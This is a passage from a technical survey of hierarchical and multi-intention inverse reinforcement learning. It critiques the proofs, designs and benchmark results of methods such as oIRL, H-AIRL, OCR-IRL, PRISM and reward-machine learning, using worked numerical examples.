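1. The learner acts in the environment with its current options and records the state, action and option at every step.
2. It takes a recorded step from s to s′ under option ω and computes the discriminator's loss, which is high if the discriminator confuses the learner's steps with the demonstrator's.
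3. It then looks one step further. From s′, it tries one action from ω, as if ω had continued, and one from a newly chosen option, as if ω had ended. It adds the discounted losses on these two steps, weighted by 1 − β_ω(s′) and β_ω(s′), and adjusts the discriminators to reduce the total.
4. The discriminators supply a reward for each step, log D_ω − log(1 − D_ω).
5. The learner uses this reward to improve the option policies, the termination functions and μ, with a version of the PPO algorithm adapted to options.

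Step 3 requires trying two different actions from the same state. A simulator can do this by restoring a saved state, but a physical robot usually can't. Step 5 also includes a "deliberation cost" of 0.1, a penalty for ending options that helps keep them long. The learner therefore optimises something slightly different from the discriminators' reward.

A more serious problem is that each discriminator needs examples from its own option, but the demonstrations usually have no option labels. *oIRL* divides each demonstrated step among the options in proportion to μ(ω|s), the learner's probability of choosing option ω in state s. This ignores the action taken and the rest of the recording. For the walker in the three-cell row, μ is 0.5 everywhere under reward A, so *oIRL* would split the second move equally between the two options, even though the full recording makes it 95 per cent likely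 that the walker was right-bound at that point.

As a result, every discriminator receives the demonstrator's actions in the same proportions in any given state. Options can still specialise in different parts of the environment, but the demonstrations don't train them to behave differently in the same state. Options need to do so when, for example, picking up an object and putting it down involve passing through the same position.

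The derivation of the loss also has problems. Like maximum-entropy IRL, *oIRL* makes a trajectory's probability depend on the exponential of a sum, but it sums the discounted return from each step instead of the reward at each step. Each return includes all later rewards, so in a three-step trajectory with γ = 0.9, the reward on the last step counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 times. An appendix sets f_ω equal to the total loss, which is circular because computing the loss requires f_ω.

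### Does oIRL's theorem hold?

The theorem states that g_ω(s) equals the true reward plus a constant c_ω if the environment is deterministic and satisfies the decomposability condition, and the discriminator is trained to its optimum. The proof fails whether the true reward is one function r(s) shared by all options, as in the main text, or a separate r_ω(s) for each option, as in the appendix's proof.

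It begins correctly, with the observation that at the optimum f_ω = log π_ω(a|s). It then equates this with an advantage and writes

log π_ω(a|s) = r_ω(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

On the right-hand side, only γV(s′) depends on the action, and it is the same for every option. So the equation can hold only if all options choose actions with the same probabilities, in which case there is little point in having separate options.

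The error comes from using V, the value of choosing an option afresh, where the value of having ω in progress belongs. *oIRL* has this right in its own definition of option values, which allows for ω either continuing or ending in s′:

U_ω(s′) = (1 − β_ω(s′)) V_ω(s′) + β_ω(s′) V(s′),

where V_ω is the value of being in a state with ω running. The proof replaces U_ω(s′) with V(s′), which is correct only if ω is certain to end in s′ or if continuing is worth exactly as much as choosing again. It also subtracts V(s), but the probabilities of ω's actions add up to one only if it subtracts V_ω(s).

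The corrected result isn't in the paper, but it follows from AIRL's own argument. The equation should be the one from the previous section for a demonstrator who makes softmax choices within an option:

log π_ω(a|s) = r_ω(s) + γU_ω(s′) − V_ω(s).

Suppose each option also has its own shaping function h_ω. Matching the terms that depend on s′ shows that h_ω equals U_ω up to a constant, and matching those that depend on s then gives

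g_ω(s) = r_ω(s) + β_ω(s) × (V(s) − V_ω(s)) + c_ω.

The learned reward contains an extra term that depends on how likely the option is to end in s and how much the demonstrator gains or loses by choosing again there. If all options share one shaping function, as in the paper's formula, usually no choice of g_ω and h fits the demonstrator exactly.

Suppose the person with the two rooms is following an option that never ends in the cold room but ends half the time on reaching the warm one. A better option is available in the warm room, so choosing again there is worth 2 more than continuing. The person therefore moves towards the warm room 86 per cent of the time instead of 71. The learner infers that the warm room's reward is 2 higher than the cold room's, although the true difference is still 1. The extra 1 is half of the gain from choosing again, because the option ends only half the time.

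The extra term disappears if there is only one option, which brings back ordinary AIRL, or if the option never ends. It also disappears if choosing again is worth the same as continuing wherever the option might end. Making every option last one step doesn't remove the term, because β_ω is then 1 everywhere and the whole difference between V and V_ω enters the reward.

Even without this error, the theorem would leave a different constant c_ω for each option, and such constants can change which option looks best, as in the errand example. *oIRL* then argues that the learned option values converge to the optimal ones, but its error bounds contain the largest of these constants, and the argument gives no reason for that constant to shrink. One bound, which limits the error in the values to the largest constant plus a small term, is also too small. If every learned reward were 0.1 too high, the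 values in an endless task with γ = 0.9 would be too high by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, about ten times what the bound allows.

The experiments measure how well the learned policies perform, including in changed environments, but they don't compare g_ω with a known reward. Fu and colleagues made that comparison in their 16-state test, and an option-based version would take little compute. Without it, we can't tell whether the method recovers the true reward more reliably than its proof guarantees.

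### H-AIRL treats the running option as part of the state

Chen and colleagues' H-AIRL avoids the mistake in *oIRL*'s proof by extending the state and the action. The extended state contains the ordinary state and the previous option, and the extended action contains the next option and the primitive action. The pair of state and option is Markov, so the extended problem is an ordinary MDP and AIRL's argument applies directly. The discriminator then takes the state, the previous option, the next option and the action as inputs.

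H-AIRL learns a reward that covers the choice of option as well as the steps within it. However, it uses the simpler version of AIRL, which does not split f into a reward and a shaping term. According to Fu and colleagues' analysis, a fully trained f in this version is the log of the demonstrator's policy. Chen and colleagues present f as the demonstrator's "hierarchical reward function", but it is an advantage, like the f that led an agent to the cold room.

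H-AIRL also treats the end of an option as something the demonstrator chose. In the middle cell, the right-bound walker ends its option 10 per cent of the time and then picks either option with equal probability, so it continues as right-bound 95 per cent of the time and becomes left-bound 5 per cent of the time. The log-probabilities differ by log 19 = 2.94, so f would score switching much lower than continuing. But under reward A, the walker has no preference between the two options, and it rarely switches only because it rarely ends an option.

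Adding Fu and colleagues' split to the extended process might solve part of the problem. If the environment were deterministic and the demonstrator used a softmax to choose when to switch options, AIRL's theorem would apply to a reward g(s,ω) that depended on the state and the previous option. The learned reward would then match the true one up to a constant shared by all options. Chen and colleagues don't add the split, and it wouldn't help with a demonstrator like the walker, whose options end by chance.

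#### Directed information

H-AIRL rewards directed information to keep the options from collapsing into one. Directed information is how much the behaviour so far reduces uncertainty about the current option, beyond what the earlier options already reveal, summed over every step of the trajectory.

Before the walker's first step, both options are equally likely, so an observer has one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the first move makes one option 90 per cent likely and reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the observer gains 0.53 bits of information. If both options moved right equally often, the observer would gain none.

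Calculating the directed information exactly would require the true probability of each option given the behaviour so far, so Chen and colleagues train a neural network to estimate that probability. Using this estimate instead gives a lower bound on the directed information, which the learner can maximise. The bound also includes the entropy of the choice of option, which encourages the learner to use a variety of options.

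The network also labels the demonstrations. In each E-step, the learner samples options from it for every demonstrated trajectory, so uncertain steps get different labels in different rounds. This preserves more of the uncertainty than Option-GAIL's single best sequence. But the network labels each step using only what happened up to that step, so it can't use evidence from later actions.

The directed information term also weakens the argument that the learner recovers the demonstrator's policy. The proof covers only the imitation part of the objective, but the learner maximises a weighted sum of imitation and directed information. If the demonstrator's options are hard to recognise, this sum rewards the learner for making its own more distinct.

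#### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested H-AIRL on three simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. They compared it with a version that leaves out directed information and another that uses GAIL instead of AIRL. The table gives the average total reward and, for the learners, the standard deviation.

| Task | Demonstrator | H-AIRL | Without directed information | GAIL instead of AIRL |
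|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,140 | 3,502 ± 111 | 1,841 ± 401 | 2,574 ± 920 |
| Walker | 5,318 | 4,354 ± 193 | 3,951 ± 631 | 3,813 ± 713 |
| AntPusher | 116 | 114 ± 3 | 82 ± 40 | 80 ± 30 |

Directed information made a large difference on Hopper. On Walker, the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs of the two reduced versions, and three runs are too few to conclude much.

The comparison with earlier methods is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that H-AIRL and even its two reduced versions beat Option-GAIL, H-AIRL clearly so, which means Option-GAIL must have scored below 1,841 on Hopper in their runs. Jing and colleagues report about twice that score for Option-GAIL on Hopper, and their scores for it on both Hopper and Walker2d are higher than H-AIRL's. The two papers used different demonstrations and scoring rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But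 differences in set-up seem to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

None of these scores measures how accurate the learned reward is. On Hopper, H-AIRL scored higher than its demonstrator, which is useful in a robot but means that it didn't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends H-AIRL to demonstrations of several tasks. It adds a variable for the task, which must be inferred along with the options if the demonstrations have no labels. The method again uses extended states and actions, and searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour make the demonstrations equally likely, so this search can't determine which of them is the true one.

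### OCR-IRL starts from known options

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents OCR-IRL, a method that has no discriminator. It needs a recording with the option labelled at every step, the demonstrator's policy over options, and each option's policy and termination function, written as formulas with adjustable parameters. It then looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's parameters would be optimal. The method doesn't discover options, and its designers assigned them by hand for each test environment.

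#### Finding the values

If the parameters are optimal, a small change to any of them can't increase the expected return, so the gradient of the return must be zero. For the parameters θ of the option policies, this gives

Σ m(s,ω) ∇π_ω(a|s) Q(s,ω,a) = 0, summed over states, options and actions,

where m(s,ω) is the expected discounted number of steps spent in s with ω running, and Q(s,ω,a) is the value of taking action a there. The method estimates m from the recording and already knows π_ω, so the only unknowns are the values Q, and the equations are linear in them.

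The parameters of the termination functions give a second set of equations:

Σ m′(s,ω) ∇β_ω(s) (V_ω(s) − V(s)) = 0, summed over states and options,

where m′ counts visits in the same way but starts from the state after the first step. These equations say that the demonstrator couldn't do better by ending options slightly earlier or later. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds a set of basic solutions that can be combined to produce all the others.

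The unknowns usually far outnumber the equations. If the recording contains 1,000 different combinations of state, option and action, and the options have 30 parameters in total, the solutions have at least 970 free dimensions.

The equations also make no allowance for the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose one parameter sets how often an option turns right at a junction, and the demonstrator turns right 75 per cent of the time. If turning right were better, increasing the parameter would raise the return and the gradient wouldn't be zero. The method therefore assigns equal value to left and right. A learner that assumed softmax choice with κ = 1 would infer from the same behaviour that turning right is worth log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than turning left.

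If one parameter controls the choice at two junctions that the demonstrator visits equally often, turning right can be better at one junction as long as it is worse by the same amount at the other. The method can infer a preference between actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes, but only when the policy has too few parameters to adjust each choice separately. The result therefore depends on how the designer parameterized the policy as well as on what the demonstrator did.

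The termination equations have a similar effect. If every state has its own termination parameter, the equations require continuing to be worth exactly as much as choosing again in any state where the option sometimes ends. This requirement can rule out the true reward when the demonstrator's options end out of habit.

#### Turning values into rewards

Next, the method converts each solution into an option-wise reward by potential shaping. It uses the value on arrival, U_ω, as the potential, which gives

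r′_ω(s,a) = Q(s,ω,a) − U_ω(s) = Q(s,ω,a) − V_ω(s) + β_ω(s) × (V_ω(s) − V(s)).

The last term has the same form as the one missing from *oIRL*'s theorem, and *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes it. But the potential depends on the option as well as the state, so the shaping doesn't cancel when the agent switches options.

Suppose that someone at home can take a two-step trip to a café. Each step costs 1, γ = 0.9, and being at the café is worth 7. The option never ends before the café and always ends there. It is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3 after the first step and −1 + 0.9 × 5.3 = 3.77 at the start. The converted rewards are

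−1 + 0.9 × 5.3 − 3.77 = 0 for the first step, and

−1 + 0.9 × 7 − 5.3 = 0 for the second.

A trip worth −100 would also get a reward of zero at every step, because the conversion subtracts each option's value at the start. If all the options are of this kind, the converted rewards still penalise wrong turns within an option but give an agent no reason to prefer one option to another. The demonstrator's choices between options then have no effect on the result, even though they are the main evidence about the reward when options are fixed skills.

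#### Choosing one reward

Many candidates remain, and some are clearly wrong. The gradient is also zero at a minimum of the return, so some candidates make the demonstrator's parameters the worst nearby instead of the best. The method uses second derivatives to exclude these. At a maximum, the return curves downwards in every direction, so the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is negative definite.

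*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that real data rarely meet this condition strictly, so it uses a shortcut. It keeps only the basic rewards whose Hessians are negative definite and combines them with weights w whose squares sum to one, chosen to make the trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, as negative as possible.

Because there is one Hessian for the policies and another for the terminations, the designer must also decide how much each should count. If t_θ and t_ϑ list the traces of the basic rewards for the two Hessians, the solution is

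w = −(λ_θ t_θ + λ_ϑ t_ϑ) / ‖λ_θ t_θ + λ_ϑ t_ϑ‖,

where λ_θ and λ_ϑ are positive numbers that the designer picks. (The paper's printed formula has w on both sides.)

Suppose there are two basic rewards, with policy traces of −3 and −4 and termination traces of −12 and −5. Putting almost all the emphasis on policies gives weights close to 0.6 and 0.8, while putting it on terminations gives weights close to 0.92 and 0.38. The paper suggests dividing each list of traces by its Euclidean length, which gives 0.79 and 0.61. The ratio of the first weight to the second ranges from 0.75 to 2.4, although the demonstrations are the same in all three cases and every combination passes the same tests.

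The paper says the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights would make one total trace more negative without making the other less so. This describes the trade-off between the two measures of curvature and doesn't show whether the reward is the demonstrator's. The result also depends on the units of the basic rewards. Doubling one basic reward doubles its traces and therefore its weight before rescaling, so its contribution relative to the others quadruples.

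Choosing the reward with the sharpest curvature means assuming that small changes in behaviour would have lowered the demonstrator's reward as much as possible. If such changes made little difference to the demonstrator, the method would reject the true reward for one that penalised them more.

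## What if the demonstrator pursues a different goal in each stretch?

Behaviour may come in stretches because the demonstrator has options, which are practised ways of acting, or because the demonstrator's goal changes. Suppose the landmark on the commuter's long route is a bakery. The commuter may pass it out of habit, or may want breakfast first and then want to get to work. In the second case, the commuter needs no options and can choose afresh at every step, but the reward changes halfway.

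Each goal has its own option-wise reward, and the policy that pursues the goal serves as the option's policy. There is no longer a shared step reward to explain why the demonstrator started one option and not another, so the model has to describe the order of goals separately, as random or as dependent on what has happened so far. Each goal's reward also has its own scale, so the learner can't tell whether the commuter would skip breakfast to be on time.

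### Letting the data set the number of goals

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) explain each recorded step by a subgoal, which in the simplest case is one state with a positive reward and zero reward everywhere else. They model the demonstrator as choosing actions by a softmax over the optimal action values for the current subgoal. Because the number of subgoals is unknown, they use a Dirichlet-process prior, which allows any number and which they describe as a Chinese restaurant process. Each new step joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of steps already assigned to it, or starts a new subgoal with probability proportional to a constant η. At η = 1, the expected number of subgoals is about five in 100 steps and between seven and eight in 1,000.

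The learner starts with a rough assignment of steps to subgoals, then reconsiders one step at a time while holding the other assignments fixed. The weight of an existing subgoal is the number of other steps assigned to it, multiplied by the probability of the recorded action under that subgoal. In an invented example, the learner has assigned six of the commuter's steps to the bakery and three to the office. It now considers a tenth step, where the commuter turns east at a junction.

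| Subgoal | Prior weight | Probability of turning east | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Office | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 74% |
| A new one, drawn at random | η = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8% |

The learner draws an assignment from these shares and moves on to the next step. It also redraws the location of each subgoal based on the steps assigned to it. (The paper's formula for this redraw adds the probabilities of the steps, but its model requires multiplying them.) Only states that the demonstrator visited can be subgoals, so the learner solves the MDP in advance, once for each visited state, instead of once for every candidate reward.

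Michini and How tested the subgoal method on a grid of 400 cells with a simulated demonstrator. In one test, the demonstrator visited four subgoals and returned to its starting point. Three standard methods that fit a single reward never settled on a policy that matched the demonstrations, while the subgoal method found all four locations. When a single reward had produced the data, the subgoal method did about as well as the others.

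The method ignores the order of the steps. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, argue that this makes it hard to tell a mistake from a change of goal. In the example, the turn east gets the same shares whether it comes at the end of the walk or in the middle of the six steps towards the bakery. Suppose instead that the commuter has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the same goal from one step to the next, and that the steps immediately before and after the turn were towards the bakery. With two possible goals, the weights are 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the bakery and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the office. The turn is now 91 per cent likely to have been a slip on the way to the bakery.

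Ignoring order also makes predictions worse. According to Šošić and colleagues, the original method gives the same subgoal probabilities in every new state, based only on how many steps are assigned to each subgoal. For the commuter, it would favour the bakery by two to one even on the office stairs. Their version makes assignments depend on where and when each step happened.

They also found a problem with treating subgoals as what the demonstrator wants. Given a short path straight up a grid, the softmax model assigns too much probability to goals along the top edge and in the corners. An agent can reach these cells and stay there more easily, which raises the values of the actions that lead to them, even though the path gives no evidence that the demonstrator is heading for a corner.

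Surana and Srivastava (2014) built the persistence of goals into their model. Šošić and colleagues describe it as a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state is an MDP with its own reward, so the learner infers goals with the same kind of recursion used for hidden options. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015), in *Nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the idea to skills that recur across demonstrations. Each skill has a hidden reward that the demonstrator optimises while using it, and the prior encourages different trajectories to share skills. The method is computationally demanding because the learner has to solve several IRL problems every time it revises the segmentation.

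A destination alone doesn't fully describe some stretches. Someone carrying a full cup, for example, has to keep it upright the whole way, and a method that represents only destinations may need a series of extra subgoals to describe this. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead gives each subtask a goal and a set of constraints that apply only during that subtask.

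### Finding the boundaries first

Krishnan and colleagues (2016) avoid repeated IRL by dividing the problem into stages, which Willibald and Lee (2025) summarise in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*. The learner first finds transition states, where the motion changes in a similar way across repeated demonstrations, and clusters them. It then cuts the demonstrations at those states, fits a reward to each segment by maximum-entropy IRL, and trains a policy on those rewards.

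Each IRL problem is now short and simple, but the first stage detects changes in motion, which may not be changes of goal. A commuter who turns a corner on the way to the bakery changes direction while still pursuing the same goal. If the bakery is halfway along a straight street, the commuter's goal changes from breakfast to work without a change of direction. Repeating the demonstration doesn't help, because the corner is in the same place every day.

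The later stages can't correct a misplaced boundary. Šošić and colleagues note that each stage passes on only its single best estimate, so the inferred reward doesn't account for uncertainty about where the boundaries are. Willibald and Lee instead use subgoals to help place the boundaries, grouping steps by whether the actions lead towards a common subgoal and by features such as the force a robot's gripper applies.

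### PRISM

In all these methods, either chance or the position of a step determines when goals change. But real changes of goal often have causes that build up over time, such as hunger or fatigue. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, introduce PRISM to capture such changes. They call the goals intentions and fix their number, K, in advance.

PRISM builds on two earlier methods. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) introduced HIQL, in which the next intention depends only on the current one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) introduced SWIRL, which also accounts for recent history by including it in the state. The number of states grows quickly as the history gets longer. In a maze with 127 locations, a history of two locations requires 127²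 = 16,129 states.

PRISM uses a small recurrent neural network instead, with about 50,000 parameters. The network reads the trajectory one step at a time, updates a running summary of what has happened, and outputs a probability f_k for each intention. Training is a form of expectation-maximisation:

1. For each step, the learner multiplies f_k by the probability of the recorded action under intention k, and rescales the results to sum to one.
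2. It trains the network to output these weights.
3. It refits each intention's reward to all the steps, weighted in the same way.

Suppose the network gives a mouse a 70 per cent chance of seeking water and a 30 per cent chance of going home. The mouse turns left, which has probability 0.2 if it is seeking water and 0.9 if it is going home. Multiplying the two probabilities for each intention gives 0.14 and 0.27. Divided by their sum, these become weights, so this step counts 34 per cent towards the water reward and 66 per cent towards the home reward.

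Sheng and colleagues prove that steps 2 and 3 are separate problems and that each reward can be fitted independently of the others. The intentions at different time steps are also independent given the network's outputs, so step 1 takes computation proportional to n × K for n time steps. HIQL needs n × K², but the forward recursion for options also needs only n × K.

#### The closed-form reward step

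PRISM computes each reward directly with inverse action-value iteration (IAVI), a method from 2020, so it doesn't need to solve the MDP for one candidate reward after another. IAVI assumes a softmax choice with κ = 1 among actions whose values are based on optimal behaviour afterwards. If, in some state, left turns have a total weight of 7.5 under an intention and right turns have 2.5, the best-fitting policy turns left 75 per cent of the time, which again puts the difference in value at 1.10. Because the most frequent action in each state is also the best one, the learner can write all these differences as linear equations in the rewards and solve them by least squares.

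Every softmax policy has some reward that fits it, so the reward step doesn't restrict the behaviour that PRISM can fit. A model with K fixed policies and no rewards would reach the same likelihood. PRISM's fit can show that an animal switches between several ways of behaving, but not that each one comes from a goal rather than a habit. Each intention's reward also has the usual ambiguity of a single reward. With three intentions and 127 locations, that leaves 381 free numbers, which least squares sets by convention.

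#### Results

The first test is a five-by-five grid in which a simulated agent heads for one corner but sometimes gives up and goes to the opposite one. Each time the agent meets a barrier, a hidden frustration counter rises by one, and the agent switches goals with probability 0.15 times the count, up to a maximum of 0.9. The agent has a 33 per cent chance of persisting through three encounters. HIQL can't represent the counter, because in its model the chance of switching doesn't depend on how many barriers came before.

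PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best over 1,024 trajectories, with HIQL close behind. Sheng and colleagues also measured how far the values implied by each learned reward were from the true values. For the "abandon" intention, the average error was 5.60 for PRISM, 6.12 for HIQL and 6.74 for IAVI with a single reward. For the "goal" intention, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but their table shows that IAVI had the lowest for "goal". The difference between PRISM and HIQL on "goal" is also well within the variation between test folds.

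The second data set records ten thirsty mice exploring the 127-location maze in darkness for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and set K to 3. The resulting intentions correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring, much like those SWIRL finds. PRISM's test log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, which means PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52 per cent and SWIRL gave it 48.

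The third is BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations by people controlling a robot arm remotely. To get a finite MDP, Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that Sheng and colleagues named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry", and "idle". They tested no other multi-intention method on these data. Judging by these names, the phases seem to be kinds of movement more than goals, since one covers both moving towards an object and moving away from it.

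The next table converts the test scores for different numbers of intentions into typical probabilities of the recorded action.

| Intentions (K) | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

The scores keep rising as goals are added, so we can't use them to tell how many goals there are. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice and four for the robot, partly because any further goals were hard to name. A Dirichlet-process prior would at least have penalised extra goals.

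The rise may also come from the network's input, which in the maze and the grid includes the action taken at the current step. If the mouse almost always turns left under one intention and right under another, a network that receives a left turn as input can put all its weight on the first intention. The model then gives the recorded action a probability near 1 without having predicted it. If the test scores use these weights, extra intentions raise the scores whether or not the animal has more goals, and the comparison with SWIRL may be unfair. Giving the network only the earlier actions would remove this doubt.

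### Reward machines

The commuter may have planned all along to buy bread and take it to the office, in which case the change in behaviour after the bakery doesn't reflect a new goal. No single step reward expresses this plan, because arriving at the office is worth something only if the commuter has already been to the bakery.

A reward machine handles such cases. It consists of a few nodes, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each combination of node and event. The bread plan needs two nodes, "no bread yet" and "has bread". Reaching the bakery moves the machine from the first to the second, and reaching the office earns a reward only in the second. The pair of state and node is Markov, just like the pair of state and option, so the demonstrator can use ordinary planning methods across the whole task.

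Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study how to infer the reward machine when the learner sees neither the rewards nor the current node. The learner knows the MDP and which event each state represents. It also knows a maximum-entropy demonstrator's exact action probabilities in each state after every possible history of events up to some length.

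If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the machine. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and passes them as logical constraints to a solver, which tries machines with one node, then two, and so on until one satisfies them all. Ordinary IRL then finds the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one after histories of any length. Histories of length |S| × u² are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. The proof runs the true and learned machines at once on the same events. Together with the MDP, they have at most |S| × u² joint configurations, so any longer history must repeat one, and removing the steps between the repeats leaves the final configuration unchanged.

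In the first example, an agent patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. The machine has four nodes, so the theorem calls for histories of 256 steps. With four possible events at each step, there are about 10¹⁵⁴ sequences of that length, though many can't occur on the grid. In practice, histories of six steps were enough for the method to find the true machine and its five relabelled copies.

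In another example, two outcomes with different rewards lead to the same behaviour. A robot should stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. Success earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while breaking the rule earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. Nothing the robot does after either outcome changes its reward, so it acts at random in both cases, and the learner can't distinguish them by what the robot does afterwards. When the learner was allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. When it was allowed three, it found a smaller machine that also fitted.

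The guarantee assumes exact probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues leave for later work the question of how many demonstrations would be needed. It also assumes that events determine the node, so it does not cover an agent that gives up by chance after meeting barriers, like the one in PRISM's grid.

### One walk, three explanations

Take the commuter's two routes again: the short street, which takes two steps, and the four-step road, with the bakery halfway along it. Each step still costs 1 and κ is still 1, but staying at home is now worth 0. An observer sees the commuter walk to the bakery and then to the office. At least three explanations fit:

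- **Habit.** There is one reward, worth 10 for reaching the office. The only route the commuter knows is an option that happens to pass the bakery. The walk is worth 10 − 4 = 6.
- **Switching rewards.** At first, only the bakery pays, and it pays 8. Once the commuter gets there, only the office pays. The first stretch is worth 8 − 2 = 6, and taking the short street instead is worth −2.
- **Reward machine.** The office pays 10, but only after a visit to the bakery. The walk is worth 6, and the short street is again worth −2.

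The walk has a probability of 99.8 per cent under the habit explanation and 99.7 per cent under the other two. Even a hundred identical mornings would raise the odds of the habit explanation by only 3 per cent, and no number of them would distinguish between the other two.

A method that selects the simplest machine would choose none of the three. The commuter is never in the same place both before and after visiting the bakery, so no second node is needed to distinguish any pair of histories. One node with a reward for visiting the bakery would be enough, which matches the flat learner's conclusion that the commuter likes the landmark.

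Changing the streets can separate the explanations. Each entry below is the probability of the behaviour in the first column.

| Change and behaviour | Habit | Switching rewards | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shows the commuter the short street, and the commuter takes it | 88% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The road to the bakery also closes, and the commuter goes to the office by the short street | over 99.9% | 12% | 12% |
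| A second bakery opens one step from home and five from the office, and the commuter goes there | at most 12% | 73% | 12% |

Offering the commuter the shortcut is the best test for habit. A single trip by the short street multiplies the odds of habit over either alternative by about 2,600. Each trip by the old road divides those odds by 8.4, assuming the commuter now considers the short street. A strong habit could keep the commuter from considering it even after the offer.

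Closing the road doesn't separate the other two explanations, since in both of them the office is worth nothing without the bakery. It would separate them if hunger wore off with time. A commuter with switching rewards would then leave for the office later in the morning, while one who had to bring bread would still have no reason to go.

The second bakery separates them because it is close to home but makes the whole trip two steps longer. With switching rewards, the commuter counts only the steps to breakfast, and the new bakery is one step closer. With a reward machine, the commuter plans the whole trip and usually walks to the old bakery. A literature search found no published experiment that compares all three explanations this way.

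An ordinary recording sometimes contains a test by accident. Suppose the commuter buys bread, realises that a bag is still at home, and goes back for it. A commuter with a habit would set off past the bakery again. Under either of the other explanations, the bakery would no longer matter, and the commuter would take the short street 88 per cent of the time. If the commuter did take it, the learner would have two different choices in the same place after different histories, which is the evidence Shehab and colleagues' method needs in order to add a second node.

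## Does the recovered reward still work when the world or the options change?

One reason to infer a reward instead of copying a policy is that the reward should remain useful when circumstances change. Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least three ways of testing this:

- **Policy reuse.** The learner trains in one environment and then runs the same policy in another.
- **Retraining under new dynamics.** The learner keeps only the reward and learns a new policy for it in the changed environment.
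- **Retraining with new options.** The environment stays the same, but the learner chooses from a different option set.

Reusing a policy doesn't test the recovered reward, because the learner no longer uses the reward to choose its actions. In the earlier example of the cold and warm rooms, a learner with a copied policy would usually go to the cold room after the buttons swapped functions, no matter how accurate the reward that produced the policy was.

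Fu and colleagues retrained policies when they tested AIRL. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats this retraining in the same environments, without demonstrations from the changed environments.

### oIRL's transfer tests

*oIRL* defines a disentangled reward as one that has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. Checking this requires retraining a policy on the recovered reward in the new environment, but the experiments run the already trained policy there unchanged, which the paper calls "direct policy transfer".

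In the first group of tests, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant learns to crawl sideways from demonstrations by an ordinary ant. The policy then controls either a "big" ant, with legs twice as long, or an "amputated" one, with one leg shortened. The second group has two grid tasks. In one, an agent learns to cross a row of lava through a gap in the middle and then faces a gap on the right. In the other, it learns one layout of a "flower" maze and then faces another. In the third group, the altered ants face harder tasks, either a maze with two turns or a room where the ant must push a block aside to reach its target. The figures are mean rewards over 10 runs for the grid tasks and 100 for the others.

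| Task | AIRL, no options | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big ant | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated ant | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Lava crossing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Flower maze | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Big ant, maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Amputated ant, maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Big ant, push | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
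| Amputated ant, push | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

With four options, oIRL beats AIRL on all eight tasks. With two, it scores lower than AIRL on the amputated ant, although the paper describes it as better in both crawling tests. The tables give no measure of spread, but in the ant mazes the means are success rates, because reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the 100 runs were independent, chance would be very unlikely to explain the big ant's rise from 28 to 62 per cent, but it could explain the gap between two options and four.

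Every learner falls well short of training on the true reward. The better version of oIRL reaches 81 per cent of that score on the lava crossing, between 32 and 65 per cent on the four combined tasks, 23 per cent in the flower maze and 3 per cent on the big ant. (The perfect scores on the grid tasks are odd. A successful run earns 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max the number allowed, so a mean that rounds to 1.00 needs a limit about 180 times as long as the path.)

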